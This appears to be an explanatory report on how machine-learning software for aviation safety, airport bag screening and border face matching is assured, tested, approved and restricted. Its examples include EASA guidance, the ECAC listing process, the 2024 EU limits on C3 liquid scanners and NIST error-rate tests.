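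Machine learning makes it harder to rely on rigour alone, because careful developers can follow every step and still produce a model that is wrong on some inputs. Pai expects regulators to require both a level of rigour and a numerical limit for such components, and shows how to derive the limit for a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi. Missing a sign counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking out. Under the analysis, the software may miss signs on 4 flights in 10,000. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 signs.

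The software has twelve camera images in which to find each sign. If one detection were enough and the images were independent, the software could miss the sign in 49 percent of images and still meet the target. Successive images from a moving aircraft are not independent, so the real requirement must be stricter. Assuming independence without checking it can make a system look much better than it is.

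The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a further kind of evidence called learning assurance. Its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) sets objectives for the whole process of turning data into a working model. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) describe this process as W-shaped in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Conventional aircraft development follows a V, in which engineers break requirements down into parts, then test the parts and finally the whole against those requirements. EASA's version adds phases for training the model and for checking both the learning process and the result.

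For a bag scanner, the developers would begin by defining the operating domain, which covers the scanner models the software will run on, the bag sizes it must handle, and the types and quantities of threat it must find. They would then derive the data requirements from that domain. If it includes winter travel, the images must include coats and boots, and the threats in the images must be labelled correctly. In EASA's terms, a data set has to be complete, representative and accurate.

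During training, developers must avoid both a model too simple to separate threats from clutter and one fitted so closely to its training images that it fails on new ones. They then verify the model against its requirements. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA wants a quantified bound on how much worse the model may perform on unseen data, and evidence that its behaviour stays stable across the whole operating domain, including its edges. Once the system is in service, the operator monitors it for falling performance, data that has drifted from what the model learned, misuse and cyber attacks.

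In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it wants evidence of how a model was developed as well as test results, because the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. If nobody recorded where the training images came from, the model may have scored well only because some of the same images were in the test.

The same paper has a rule about software tools that would suit checkpoints. A tool may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without checking it, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Under alarm-only viewing, nobody checks the bags that the software clears, so the software would need to be qualified. An officer who looks at every image provides some verification, but it is hardly independent if the software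 has already drawn boxes around the items it flags as suspicious.

### Where the rules stood in 2026

None of this European guidance was binding in September 2026. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work for the Asia-Pacific authorities did not include one.

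On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and gave the public ten weeks to comment. EASA describes it as the last issue planned under its current AI roadmap. It covers more techniques and adds Level 3 systems, which operate with little or no human intervention as events unfold. Screening software under alarm-only viewing would arguably be at Level 3 for the bags it clears and at Level 1 (assistance to a human) for the bags it flags.

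Industry has been writing its own standard for machine learning in aircraft through a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the standards bodies that also produce much of the guidance for conventional systems. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard, AS6983, as forthcoming.

Even when these documents are final, they may not apply to checkpoints. The second issue of EASA's concept paper covers applications related to safety or the environment. Its worked examples include software for finding damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts and debris on runways, but none for finding weapons in bags. Screening equipment has its own approval rules and laboratories. A screening authority can still borrow the method used in aviation safety, particularly the assurance case.

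### An assurance case for one algorithm

Kapusta and colleagues define an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Writers usually split the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a particular test or record to support it. The committee behind AS6983 has developed a framework for such cases in aviation.

An invented example is software that searches for explosives in images of carry-on bags from one model of computed tomography scanner. The main claim in its assurance case is that, at a given airport and operating threshold, version 4 of the software detects at least 95 percent of each of twenty listed types of explosive and flags no more than 5 percent of harmless bags. The claim deliberately covers only whether the software raises an alarm, so whether officers then find the explosive would need a separate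 case.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed types cover the threats attackers will use | Specialists drew up the list from past attacks and current intelligence | The dated list, with a reason for each entry | An attacker may use something else |
| The software detects at least 95% of each type | Four or fewer misses in 181 trials rule out a 5% miss rate | Results for 181 separately packed bags of each type | A type that falls just short can still pass about one time in twenty, and the same few people may have packed every bag |
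| It flags at most 5% of harmless bags | Passengers' own bags are a large and varied sample | 450 false alarms among 10,000 bags at the airport | Passengers pack differently in another season |
| The results hold for bags that are new to the software | The developers kept training and test images apart | Records of the origin of every image | Near-copies of one bag may be in both sets |
| Deliberate evasion is difficult | A skilled team tried to evade the software and failed | A report on the team's methods, access and time | A real attacker may have more time or a better idea |
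| The airport runs what the laboratory tested | The software version, threshold and image quality match those in the test | Configuration records and daily image checks | A part may wear out between checks |

Scanning the 3,620 test bags in the second row would take about eight hours at 450 bags an hour. Packing them differently enough to count as separate trials would take far longer. A reviewer should ask how the laboratory varied the bags before looking at the score.

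The most serious doubt is in the first row, and a rough calculation shows how much it matters. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to treat an assumption, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. Write A for the assumption that the next threat resembles a listed type, and m for the miss rate on listed types. Then

P(miss) ≤ P(A) × m + (1 − P(A))

If officials are 90 percent confident in A and the tests show that m is at most 5 percent, the bound on the chance of missing the next threat is 14.5 percent. Further testing that showed m was at most 1 percent would lower the bound to 10.9 percent, and even a scanner that never missed a listed type would leave it at 10 percent. If officials instead extended the list and their confidence in A rose to 95 percent, the bound would fall to 9.75 percent with no improvement in the test score.

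The 90 percent is a judgement, and specialists who agree on every test result may still disagree about it. It can also fall without anyone at the airport noticing, if attackers learn what is on the list. Some engineers reject such numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that practitioners they respected thought estimating probabilities for design faults wasted effort and invited self-delusion. The two researchers replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. For the bag scanner, their reply seems right as long as officials use the figure to decide what to investigate next and do not publish it as the scanner's miss rate.

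A developer may also want credit for its record. If its previous nine versions all met the standard, an observer with no other information should still expect a 1 in 11 chance that the next one won't, according to a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper. That figure is generous to the developer because the formula treats every version as a fair sample of the same process. Adding the record to a test with no failures strengthens the case somewhat, but in their analysis combining such evidence never produced a dramatic improvement.

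An assurance case has an advantage over a checklist with a total score. In the scheme by Sridhar and colleagues, reviewers score four processes, from development to quality assurance, and the weighted average gives the level of confidence. If one process carried a tenth of the weight and scored zero while the others were perfect, the total would be 90, which the scheme labels "Optimal Assurance". In an assurance case, a row with no evidence leaves the main claim unsupported, however good the other rows are.

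Assurance cases have their own weakness because the people who write them usually want the system approved. Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers tend to combine different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly, and a neat table can hide this. A reviewer who has no stake in the approval and has the authority to add entries to the last column is probably more useful than testing another hundred bags.

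### What carries over from safety to security

The practice of grading rigour by the severity of failure transfers easily from avionics to security screening. A missed bomb can destroy an aircraft, so bomb-detection software deserves at least as much scrutiny as avionics whose failure would do the same. Records of data and software versions are just as useful against attacks as against accidents, because a team needs to know which images trained its model to tell which threats were missing from them.

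The operating domain needs adapting for security. A safety engineer can declare that a landing system works only in daylight, and pilots will switch it off at night. An attacker may prefer to work outside the declared limits, so a bag scanner has to treat anything outside its domain as an alarm. The shield alarm, for checked bags that X-rays cannot penetrate, already works this way. Learned software needs something similar for images unlike those it trained on, although it can fail to recognise that an image is unfamiliar.

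Some of the strongest methods in aviation safety require knowing the right answer for every case in advance. Christensen and colleagues study collision-avoidance software, for which a large table already lists the correct advice in each situation. They compress the table into a neural network, compare the two at every entry, and store the entries that the network gets wrong in a smaller table that overrides it. The combined system gives the right advice for every entry. No such table exists for luggage screening, because nobody can list every possible image of a bag with a bomb in it.

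Numerical safety targets transfer least well to checkpoints. Pai could derive an acceptable miss rate from an acceptable rate of harm because an analyst can estimate how many signs an aircraft passes on a flight. Nobody knows the equivalent number for a checkpoint, which is the base rate of bombs.

For the same reason, a long period without incidents is weaker evidence in security than in safety. An engine control system has to work on every flight, so ten years of flights without a failure are ten years of successful trials. But if nobody tried to bring a bomb through a checkpoint in ten years, the absence of bombings includes no trials of its bag scanner, and n in the zero-failure bound is zero. Officials can create some trials through covert tests, but these only show how the checkpoint handles threats the testers thought of.

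## How bag-screening software is approved, and how approval is withdrawn

Few airports could test a scanner on thousands of bags before buying it, so they depend on governments to test the equipment. In the European Union, the European Commission sets performance standards, laboratories in several countries test equipment against them, and the Commission decides whether airports may install it. Approved equipment can still turn out to miss things it should find. This happened in 2024 with Europe's most advanced cabin-baggage scanners, and the Commission restricted all of them at once.

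### From a performance standard to the EU Stamp

European law sets several standards for scanners that search cabin bags for explosives. A scanner must meet standard C3 before passengers may leave both laptops and liquids in their bags. APID software has three separate standards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires the software to detect prohibited items and raise an alarm, but gives no detection rate. The detailed requirements are in an unpublished decision, C(2015) 8005.

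A manufacturer starts by requesting a test from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), through which European governments, including some outside the EU, cooperate on aviation. The test centres in its Common Evaluation Process use agreed methods, so that governments can compare a German laboratory's result with a Dutch one. A management group then decides whether the equipment meets the standard, and ECAC publishes a list of the equipment that does. The list leaves out failures, so an airport cannot tell from it how many attempts a scanner needed to pass.

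The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/111* (2020) generally allows airports to install new screening equipment only if it has an approval mark called the EU Stamp or a temporary status called "EU Stamp pending". Equipment that ECAC has confirmed receives the pending status automatically, and airports may use it straight away. When the Commission grants the full Stamp, it records the equipment in a database, and member states normally have to recognise the approval. APID software has also needed the Stamp since April 2023.

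ECAC says on its website that its evaluation "does not constitute an approval or certification of the equipment" and leaves that decision to the authorities in each country. Companies and the trade press are less careful with these terms. SeeTrue (2026), an Israeli-founded software company, announced in January that it had received "ECAC certification", and Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, used the same word for a competitor's listing in April.

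When something goes wrong with a scanner, the Commission can order airports to restrict or stop using it, but ECAC cannot. A favourable laboratory result is enough for airports to start using equipment at checkpoints before the Commission makes its final decision. The Commission may ask for more information about a test report, but the rules do not require it to run its own test, so a gap in the laboratory's test is unlikely to be found later in the process.

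Member states can also approve equipment themselves if they want stricter requirements or have their own approval system. They must notify the Commission, and national approval does not give the equipment the EU Stamp, so other countries need not accept it. The first APID software entered European use this way. Smiths Detection (2024), a British-owned scanner manufacturer, announced in October 2024 that the Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator had approved its software after tests by TNO, a Dutch research organisation. According to Passenger Terminal Today, the software met EU standard 1 and some additional Dutch requirements. SeeTrue obtained a Dutch approval in April 2025. ECAC first listed APID software in January 2026, almost three years after the Stamp became compulsory for such software.

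### What an approval covers

The APID list of 28 July 2026 had entries for two developers, both of which met standard 1 (ECAC, 2026). Each entry specified a combination of scanner, software, trays and operating procedure, which ECAC calls a configuration. The table gives the details.

| | SeeTrue | Smiths Detection |
|---|---|---|
| First listed | 7 January 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| Scanner | Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT | HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, including the Model S |
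| Software version | 41.11.0 | 20-72-11 and 20-78-41 |
| Trays (part numbers) | Vanderlande (095527-727), Leidos/MacDonald Humfrey (12043-SLT), Rapiscan/Herbert (101019470) | Smiths Detection (34482148, 34506084, 34496512, 34493797, 34495373), MacDonald Humfrey (34460689) |
| Concept of operations | Rapiscan 920CT APIDS Test ConOps V1.1, dated 17 January 2023 | 95596016 |

The trays matter because one appears in every image, and the software has to separate it from the bag. Scanner manufacturers seem to adjust their software for different trays. ECAC's (2026) list of explosives scanners for cabin bags shows the Rapiscan 920CT with version 9.17.01 of its detection software for one make of tray and version 9.17.02 for two others, all listed on the same day in 2019. An airport that bought cheaper trays could therefore leave the tested configuration without changing anything in the scanner.

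The concept of operations is the written procedure for using the equipment. The manufacturer must supply one, the laboratory must follow it during the test, and the airport must follow it afterwards. A detection rate measured with laptops outside the bag is weak evidence of how well the equipment screens bags that still contain them. The procedure matters especially for APID software, because EU rules allow the software to analyse images that a screener would otherwise have to view. Bielby reports that Smiths' software can now support alarm-only viewing.

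These precise entries help only if they are correct. In January 2026, the first APID list (ECAC, 2026) gave the part number of SeeTrue's Herbert tray as 42112482. Later lists give 101019470 and record a correction on 6 February. The error was probably clerical, but for a month an airport checking its trays against the list could have reached the wrong conclusion. ECAC notes that manufacturers provide the configuration details.

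SeeTrue makes software for other companies' scanners, and ECAC notes that it tested the software and scanners together with the scanner manufacturers' support and consent. EU rules require combined equipment to meet the standards both as separate components and as a system. This is sensible because a weakness in a scanner's images may make the software that reads them less reliable. But a developer can hardly get a combination tested if the scanner manufacturer refuses to cooperate, and some manufacturers sell competing software.

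Neither entry gives a detection rate, a false alarm rate or the number of trials, so an airport comparing the two products can tell that both reached standard 1, but not which one misses fewer knives.

### Changes after the test

Manufacturers change their products more often than laboratories can fully retest them. ECAC therefore has a procedure for changes that should not affect detection, and it used this procedure for Smiths' APID entry on 20 May 2026. The change was probably the addition of the Model S, a lighter version of the 6040 CTiX scanner. In the list from ECAC (2026), the entry covered only the standard 6040 CTiX in April but included the Model S by July.

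One such review concerned the explosives software on the same scanner. In a January 2022 letter, ECAC told Smiths that it would extend the existing approvals to the Model S (ECAC, 2022). AviationSouk's sales listing, *HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX*, describes the Model S as 20 centimetres narrower and 350 kilograms lighter than the standard model. The German laboratory ICT had reviewed evidence from Smiths, and the management group had agreed that the new hardware did not affect detection. The letter mentions no new full test.

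That one review covered nine versions of the detection software, including 20-50-00, whose approval the Commission suspended two years later. No public information connects the suspension with the Model S, and the problem may well have existed on the original hardware too. But the case shows that a review of this kind can carry a weakness over to new equipment, because reviewers check whether the change makes detection worse, not whether the original result was right.

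A full test for every new tray or casing would be slow and expensive, and could discourage manufacturers from making improvements. For machine-learning software, a reasonable compromise would be to scan the same set of test bags on the old and new hardware and compare the results. Image differences that an engineer considers trivial can still change what the software detects, so an argument based on the scanner's design could be wrong.

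### The American route

In the United States, TSA writes the detection standards, and the Transportation Security Laboratory, which belongs to TSA's parent department, tests equipment against them. TSA then certifies the equipment, buys most of it and runs the checkpoints. European airports often pay for their own scanners and have no control over the standards. Making one agency responsible for the whole result, as the United States does, should make it easier to correct a weak standard, but that agency may be reluctant to admit the weakness because it also bought the scanners.

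In July 2026, SeeTrue (2026) announced that its software was the first AI product to receive TSA certification for detecting prohibited items with the Analogic ConneCT scanner. It also said it had installed the software in lanes for pre-vetted passengers at Indianapolis and at several airports serving World Cup host cities. The announcement quotes the company's chief executive but no TSA official, and it doesn't specify which version of the standard the software met. SeeTrue also describes its ECAC listing as an "approval", although ECAC says the listing is not one. Until TSA confirms the certification and its scope, an airport should treat the announcement as a vendor's claim. No standard for this software can guarantee error-free screening, although the chief executive described airport checkpoints as having "zero margin for error".

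The two systems have recently moved closer together. TSA joined the European evaluation process on 9 June 2025 under a memorandum of understanding. According to ECAC's *Signature of Memorandum of Understanding with the US authorities* (2025), the memorandum is meant to harmonise standards and testing methods and make mutual recognition easier. TSA attended its first management group meeting nine days after joining. ECAC's *CEP Management Group welcomes US Transportation Security Administration* (2025) mentions the extra testing capacity TSA would bring. The parties extended the memorandum in May 2026 (ECAC, 2026).

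Mutual recognition would spare manufacturers a second round of tests and let new equipment reach airports sooner. But a gap in one test could then affect checkpoints on both sides of the Atlantic. Two laboratories that test independently, with different bags, are more likely to notice each other's mistakes. Governments could keep some of this benefit by sharing results while varying the test items.

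### When approved scanners fell short

The 100 ml limit on liquids in cabin bags dates from 2006, when the authorities foiled a plot to attack transatlantic flights with liquid explosives. According to Scientific American, a bottle of shampoo could be hard to tell from something dangerous on the flat X-ray images of the time, so the authorities limited bottle size. Computed tomography scanners seemed likely to make the limit unnecessary. The Commission approved scanners to standard C3 after receiving evidence from the ECAC process that they met it, and airports with approved scanners could let passengers carry larger bottles.

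By July 2024, airports in countries including Germany, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands and Sweden had C3 scanners. ACI EUROPE's *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* (2024), a statement from the European airports' association, reports that their average price is eight times that of the X-ray machines they replaced and that they cost four times as much to maintain.

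On 23 April 2024, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1177* (2024) suspended the EU Stamp of one scanner configuration, the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX with software version 20-50-00. The European Commission had received technical information showing that this configuration did not perform as required on liquids, aerosols and gels. Airports could keep using the scanners, but only for containers of up to 330 ml.

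Britain, which approves scanners separately, brought back the 100 ml limit at six regional airports in June. A government spokesperson said the aim was to allow time to improve the systems. The Independent's *EU to reintroduce 100ml liquids rule at airport security* reported that security staff then rejected so many bags that passengers queued for three hours at several airports, including Birmingham.

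The problem affected more than one configuration. On 29 July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) announced that the existing C3 configurations needed revision to improve their performance. ECAC states and laboratories had validated the information behind this conclusion. From 1 September, airports could use any C3 scanner approved before August 2024 only for containers of up to 100 ml. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2109* (2024) lifted the earlier suspension on the same day, since the general limit now covered that configuration too. Although its suspension had ended, the scanner that had first failed was now subject to a stricter limit than before.

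The Commission described this as a temporary technical issue, not a response to a new threat, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission applies temporary restrictions on liquid screening at certain EU airports* (2024). Gulf Today's *European airports reimpose 100ml limit on liquid items in hand baggage* (2024) reported an ECAC finding that the software was not reliable for containers above 330 ml. The regulation gives no specific reason for choosing 100 ml instead. The lower limit had the advantage of being familiar to passengers and staff, because airports without C3 scanners already applied it.

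The reason so many approved scanners fell short is not public. A fault in one manufacturer's software could explain the April suspension, but not a limit on every C3 scanner. ECAC lists C3 configurations from Analogic, SureScan, Leidos, Nuctech and Rapiscan as well as Smiths. Some of their products may share components, but these companies probably did not all make the same mistake independently. More likely, the original tests did not cover large containers thoroughly enough, and several products passed for that reason. When the limit was later lifted, ECAC had to accept a testing method from outside its own process for the larger volumes, which gives this explanation some support.

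If the tests were at fault, airports may have relied on the weak result for more than two years before the suspension, since version 20-50-00 already had C3 status by January 2022. During that time, passengers at some airports may have carried large bottles through scanners that could not reliably check them. Nobody has reported an attack that exploited this weakness, but attacks are so rare that this is little reassurance.

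### What airports objected to

ACI EUROPE said its members would comply with the 100 ml limit, but complained that the Commission was penalising the airports that had invested first. Those airports had bought the scanners in good faith after the EU approved them without restrictions. Now they had to pay for extra staff and rearranged checkpoints, and had lost the main benefit of their investment. The association also pointed out that the Commission had set no timetable for lifting the limit, and said the decision raised doubts about how far airports could trust EU approvals.

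Some of this criticism is fair. Airports could not have discovered the problem themselves, because they could not see the detailed standard and probably could not see the test reports either. If airports alone pay when an approval proves wrong, they have a good reason to let others buy new equipment first, even when it detects more. Governments could share the cost, or purchase contracts could require the manufacturer to pay it.

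Leaving the scanners unrestricted to protect those investments would be much harder to justify. An approval is based on what the authorities knew at the time, and they have to be able to change it when they learn something new. The restriction was also fairly mild, because the scanners could still search bags for solid explosives, and removing them would have meant going back to older machines. In aviation safety terms, the Commission narrowed the operating domain to conditions in which it still trusted the equipment.

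The timing is harder to defend. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 31 July but did not apply until 1 September, because airports needed time to prepare. For a month, anyone could read that all approved C3 scanners needed improvement, while many airports could still accept large bottles. The configuration suspended in April remained under its 330 ml limit, but the public rules placed no such limit on the others. The Commission may have judged the risk small or taken other measures without announcing them, but officials who promise zero tolerance for known failures would still have to explain the delay.

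The regulation also relaxed the rules on suspension. Previously, airports could keep using suspended equipment they had already installed, with extra measures to compensate, but could not install any more of it. The Commission may now allow new installations under the same measures. This lets an airport that is halfway through replacing its scanners finish the work and keep its procedures consistent. But a manufacturer may also go on selling a suspended product, which gives it less reason to repair the fault quickly.

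If equipment cannot safely remain in use even with extra measures, the Commission can withdraw its EU Stamp altogether. Airports must then stop using the equipment from the date recorded in the database. The Commission did not withdraw the Stamp from the C3 scanners.

### How the limit was lifted

The Commission had said it would lift the limit for individual configurations once revised versions passed new tests. On 31 March 2025, an ECAC group approved an exceptional procedure for recognising results from tests done outside the normal process. Britain acted first, and by 24 April its list of approved C3 scanners, the Department for Transport's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025), included the 6040 CTiX.

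Smiths asked ECAC to recognise its results on 25 June. Britain submitted the test reports on behalf of itself, four other European countries and the United States, and ECAC received them on 18 July. The management group accepted three configurations for containers of up to two litres, according to ECAC's letter to Smiths, *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025), which replaced one of 25 July. All three used the new software version 20-71-00 and differed only in their trays. In the letter, ECAC acknowledged a "difficult period" and said that the lessons learned would continue to influence the evaluation process, but did not say what they were.

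On 24 July, the Commission was still waiting for ECAC's conclusions, as Agence Europe's *European Commission awaiting conclusions of European Civil Aviation Conference* reported. By 29 July, the approval had "already been granted", according to a Commission spokesperson quoted by The Portugal News (2025). She said the technology concerned 700 scanners in 21 member states. That figure included scanners that airports were still installing, according to Agence Europe's *Around 700 scanners in use or being installed at EU airports* (2025).

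At first, passengers benefited only at airports that had the right scanner with the right software and trays. On 22 August, for example, Vilnius and Kaunas began letting passengers leave liquids in their bags, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *First in the Baltics*. Airports with other manufacturers' scanners had to keep the 100 ml limit. ACI EUROPE complained in *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025) that nobody could tell these airports when the EU would test and approve their scanners.

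ACI EUROPE also blamed the EU's testing system for taking three months longer than Britain's, but the dates in ECAC's letter make the cause less clear. Two of those months passed before Smiths made its request. ECAC decided within a week of receiving the test reports, so a faster final decision would have saved only a few days. The system may still have caused the delay if laboratories or governments took too long to agree on a method or release the results.

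The association wants the European Commission to run a single, properly funded testing and certification system in place of one that depends on countries' goodwill. The Commission proposed an EU certification system in 2016, which would have built on the ECAC process and added formal accreditation of the laboratories. Clearer responsibility would probably speed up decisions and make it easier to identify who should have noticed a problem, but it would not by itself improve the tests. A single system would still approve any scanner that its one test method wrongly passed.

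### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Much of this uncertainty remains because the detailed requirements are secret. The Commission treats the sensitive parts of C(2015) 8005 as classified information. Manufacturers receive the information they need to build their equipment, while airports and travellers see only the name of the standard. According to Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation, draft amendments are also kept out of the public register, although the European Parliament and the Council can see them.

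The usual argument for secrecy is strong here. An attacker who knew the smallest amount of explosive that must set off an alarm could carry less. Test reports would be even more useful to an attacker, since they could show which threats a particular scanner had missed.

But the authorities sometimes have to reveal a weakness to protect against it, which does much less harm if a safeguard takes effect at the same time. When the Commission suspended the Smiths configuration, it published the scanner's name, the software version and the 330 ml limit, because airports needed all three to comply. An attacker could infer that the scanner had trouble with larger containers, but airports also had to stop accepting those containers.

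Secrecy also hides mistakes by the people who set the standards and run the tests. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the C3 scanners failed because the standard was too lenient, the laboratories tested too few large bottles or the software changed after the test. Each cause needs a different remedy. A stricter standard would not help if the test could not measure whether scanners met it, and new software could pass the same inadequate test.

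The authorities could publish more without showing attackers which explosives to choose. They could state how many independently packed bags a laboratory used, how it varied them, how many times a manufacturer attempted the test and how long officials took to act after a scanner came under suspicion. Results for particular explosives, and the smallest amounts that scanners must find, should stay secret. Whether to publish an overall detection rate is harder to decide, because a low rate might make an attack look worth trying even though it would not show which explosive to use.

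Governments can let security-cleared reviewers who are independent of the manufacturers and the approving authority examine information that has to remain secret. GAO's audit of TSA's detection standards, for example, left out the classified figures but still showed the public how slowly equipment meeting a new standard reached airports.

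## How face matching at borders is tested

Face matching is easier to test than bomb detection because a laboratory cannot assemble three million different bombs, but it can form about 50 million pairs from photographs of 10,000 people. Each pair tests whether the software mistakes one person for another. Testers can therefore measure false match rates as low as one in a million, although the trials are not fully independent, since every photograph appears in thousands of pairs. It is harder to know whether the results hold at a real gate, where the light changes during the day and an impostor may have picked a passport whose owner looks like him.

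### What happens at the gate

According to Frontex (2016), the EU's border agency, an automated gate typically has one or two barriers, a document reader, a screen with instructions and a camera. The reader copies the photograph stored in the passport's chip while the traveller looks into the camera. Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) recommend that the camera capture at least ten frames a second. Software finds the face in a frame, crops it and rotates it until the eyes are level. A neural network then converts the face image and the passport photograph into templates, lists of numbers that should be similar for any two pictures of the same person. The software compares the templates to produce a similarity score. If the score is below the operating threshold, the software tries more frames until it finds a match or runs out of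 time.

Checking several frames during a visit to the gate helps genuine travellers who blink or look away, but it also gives an impostor more chances to match. If each frame gave him a 0.1 percent chance and ten frames were independent, he would get through about 1 percent of the time. Frames taken a moment apart look much alike, so the true figure is probably far closer to 0.1 percent. A test that compares single images can't establish that figure, so an agency should also measure how often a whole visit ends in a false match.

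### Fixing one error rate, then measuring the other

Both error rates depend on the threshold, so testers fix the false match rate first. Suppose they want one false match per 1,000 comparisons and have a million pairs of photographs of different people. They score every pair and set the threshold so that only 1,000 pairs reach it. Then they score 10,000 pairs that each show one person twice. If 200 of these score below the threshold, the false non-match rate is 2 percent at a false match rate of 0.1 percent. Because developers use different score scales, testers compare algorithms at the same false match rate.

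Frontex says in its best-practice guidelines that a border gate's software "shall" have a false match rate of 0.1 percent or less, and that at this setting its false non-match rate "should" not exceed 5 percent. The security limit is therefore a requirement under the guidelines and the convenience limit a strong recommendation, though the guidelines are not law.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019), which applies to the Entry/Exit System, is stricter. It requires a false non-match rate below 1 percent for faces at a false match rate of 0.05 percent. Other limits may also be in force, because *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/875* (2025), on the start of a shared EU biometric matching service, refers to separate performance requirements from 2021.

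NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation tests algorithms at a much lower false match rate, one in a million. Two of its tests use border photographs. ROC (2025), an American developer, explains that the visa-border test compares visa application photographs with live captures at the border, while the border-border test compares live captures with earlier ones. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported on NIST's March 2026 update, which covered more than 350 algorithms. An algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th in the border-border test, with a false non-match rate of 1.08 percent.

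| Limit or result | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frontex guidelines for gates, 2015 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) or less | At most 5% |
| European Commission limit for faces, 2019 | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | Below 1% |
| European Commission limit for fingerprints, 2019 | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | Below 0.5% |
| Algorithm ranked 112th in NIST's border-border test, 2026 | 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 1.08% |

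The algorithm in 112th place therefore almost meets the European limit on false non-matches, even at a false match rate 500 times lower than the European one. At least on NIST's photographs, an agency buying new software should easily meet either official limit, and the 5 percent that Frontex allowed in 2015 now looks lenient.

An agency that keeps old face matching software may miss matches that newer software would find. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by one of the NIST scientists behind the tests, compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match. Grother recommends replacing software regularly and writing contracts that allow for it.

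Testers usually measure the false match rate by pairing strangers who made no effort to resemble each other. An impostor with a choice of stolen passports will look for an owner of the same sex, similar age and similar features, so his chance of getting through may be much higher than the official limit on that rate. Identical twins are the extreme case, and Grother lists them as an exception to his otherwise very favourable account of recent algorithms. About 0.7 percent of people in the United States have an identical twin.

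### Why searching a list is harder

A watchlist camera compares each face with everyone on a list, and every comparison is another opportunity for a false match. Write f for the false match rate of a single comparison and N for the number of people on the list. A traveller who is not on the list avoids a false match only if all N comparisons come out right. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of this is (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

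1 − (1 − f)^N

The table uses a false match rate of one in a million and an imaginary airport with 100,000 travellers a day, none of whom is on the list.

| People on the list | Chance of a false match per traveller | Travellers falsely matched per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 1 million | 63% | 63,000 |

Boarding by face is practical partly because the system searches a list of only about 300 people, roughly the number on a flight. With 1,000 people on a watchlist, officers would have to question about 100 innocent travellers a day. If one listed person came through each month, there would be roughly 3,000 false matches for each real one. With a million people on the list, most travellers would falsely match someone on it, even though the same algorithm would make only one mistake in a million at a passport gate.

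The operator can raise the threshold to compensate. Under this formula, keeping the chance of a false match at 0.1 percent with a list of a million requires a false match rate of one in a billion per comparison. A threshold that strict will miss more of the people who are on the list. But the formula does not fit every product. Grother notes that for some algorithms, the false match rate per search stays roughly constant as the list grows. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, some search algorithms do more than run N separate comparisons and sort the results, so agencies have to measure those algorithms' errors in actual searches.

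To measure misses, NIST builds a gallery and searches it with new photographs of people already in it. A search counts as a miss if it does not return the right person with a score at or above the threshold. NIST measures false matches separately, by searching for people who are not in the gallery.

Recent algorithms are very good at finding a person whose picture is in the gallery they search. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, for pictures that included a full profile from 2014 and a driving licence photograph from 2021. Developers also report continued progress. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says that its latest entry in NIST's visa-border search test makes over 40 percent fewer errors than the one it submitted in 2025. But success at finding people who are in a gallery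 does not show that the software will correctly return no match for people who are not, and almost everyone who walks past a watchlist camera is not on the watchlist.

The European Commission seems to have allowed for this difficulty. Its 2019 decision limits false matches in searches to 0.1 percent. It limits misses to 1.5 percent for fingerprints alone and 1 percent for fingerprints combined with a face. It sets no limit for searches by face alone.

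The same decision shows how a limit on searches can easily become ambiguous. It repeats a legal definition of the false positive identification rate as the proportion of returned matches that do not belong to the traveller. If officials search for 1,000 people who are not in the database and one search returns a match, the rate under that definition is 100 percent, because the only match is false, even though only 0.1 percent of the searches went wrong. The decision's measurement procedure removes the traveller's own record before searching, so any match must be false, and a limit of 0.1 percent makes sense only as a share of searches.

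### Differences between groups of travellers

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) drew wide attention to demographic differences. In Grother's summary, false match rates were higher for women than for men, higher for East Asian and African people, and higher for the old and the very young. The size of the differences varied considerably between algorithms. According to NIST, some search algorithms did not show these large differences, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

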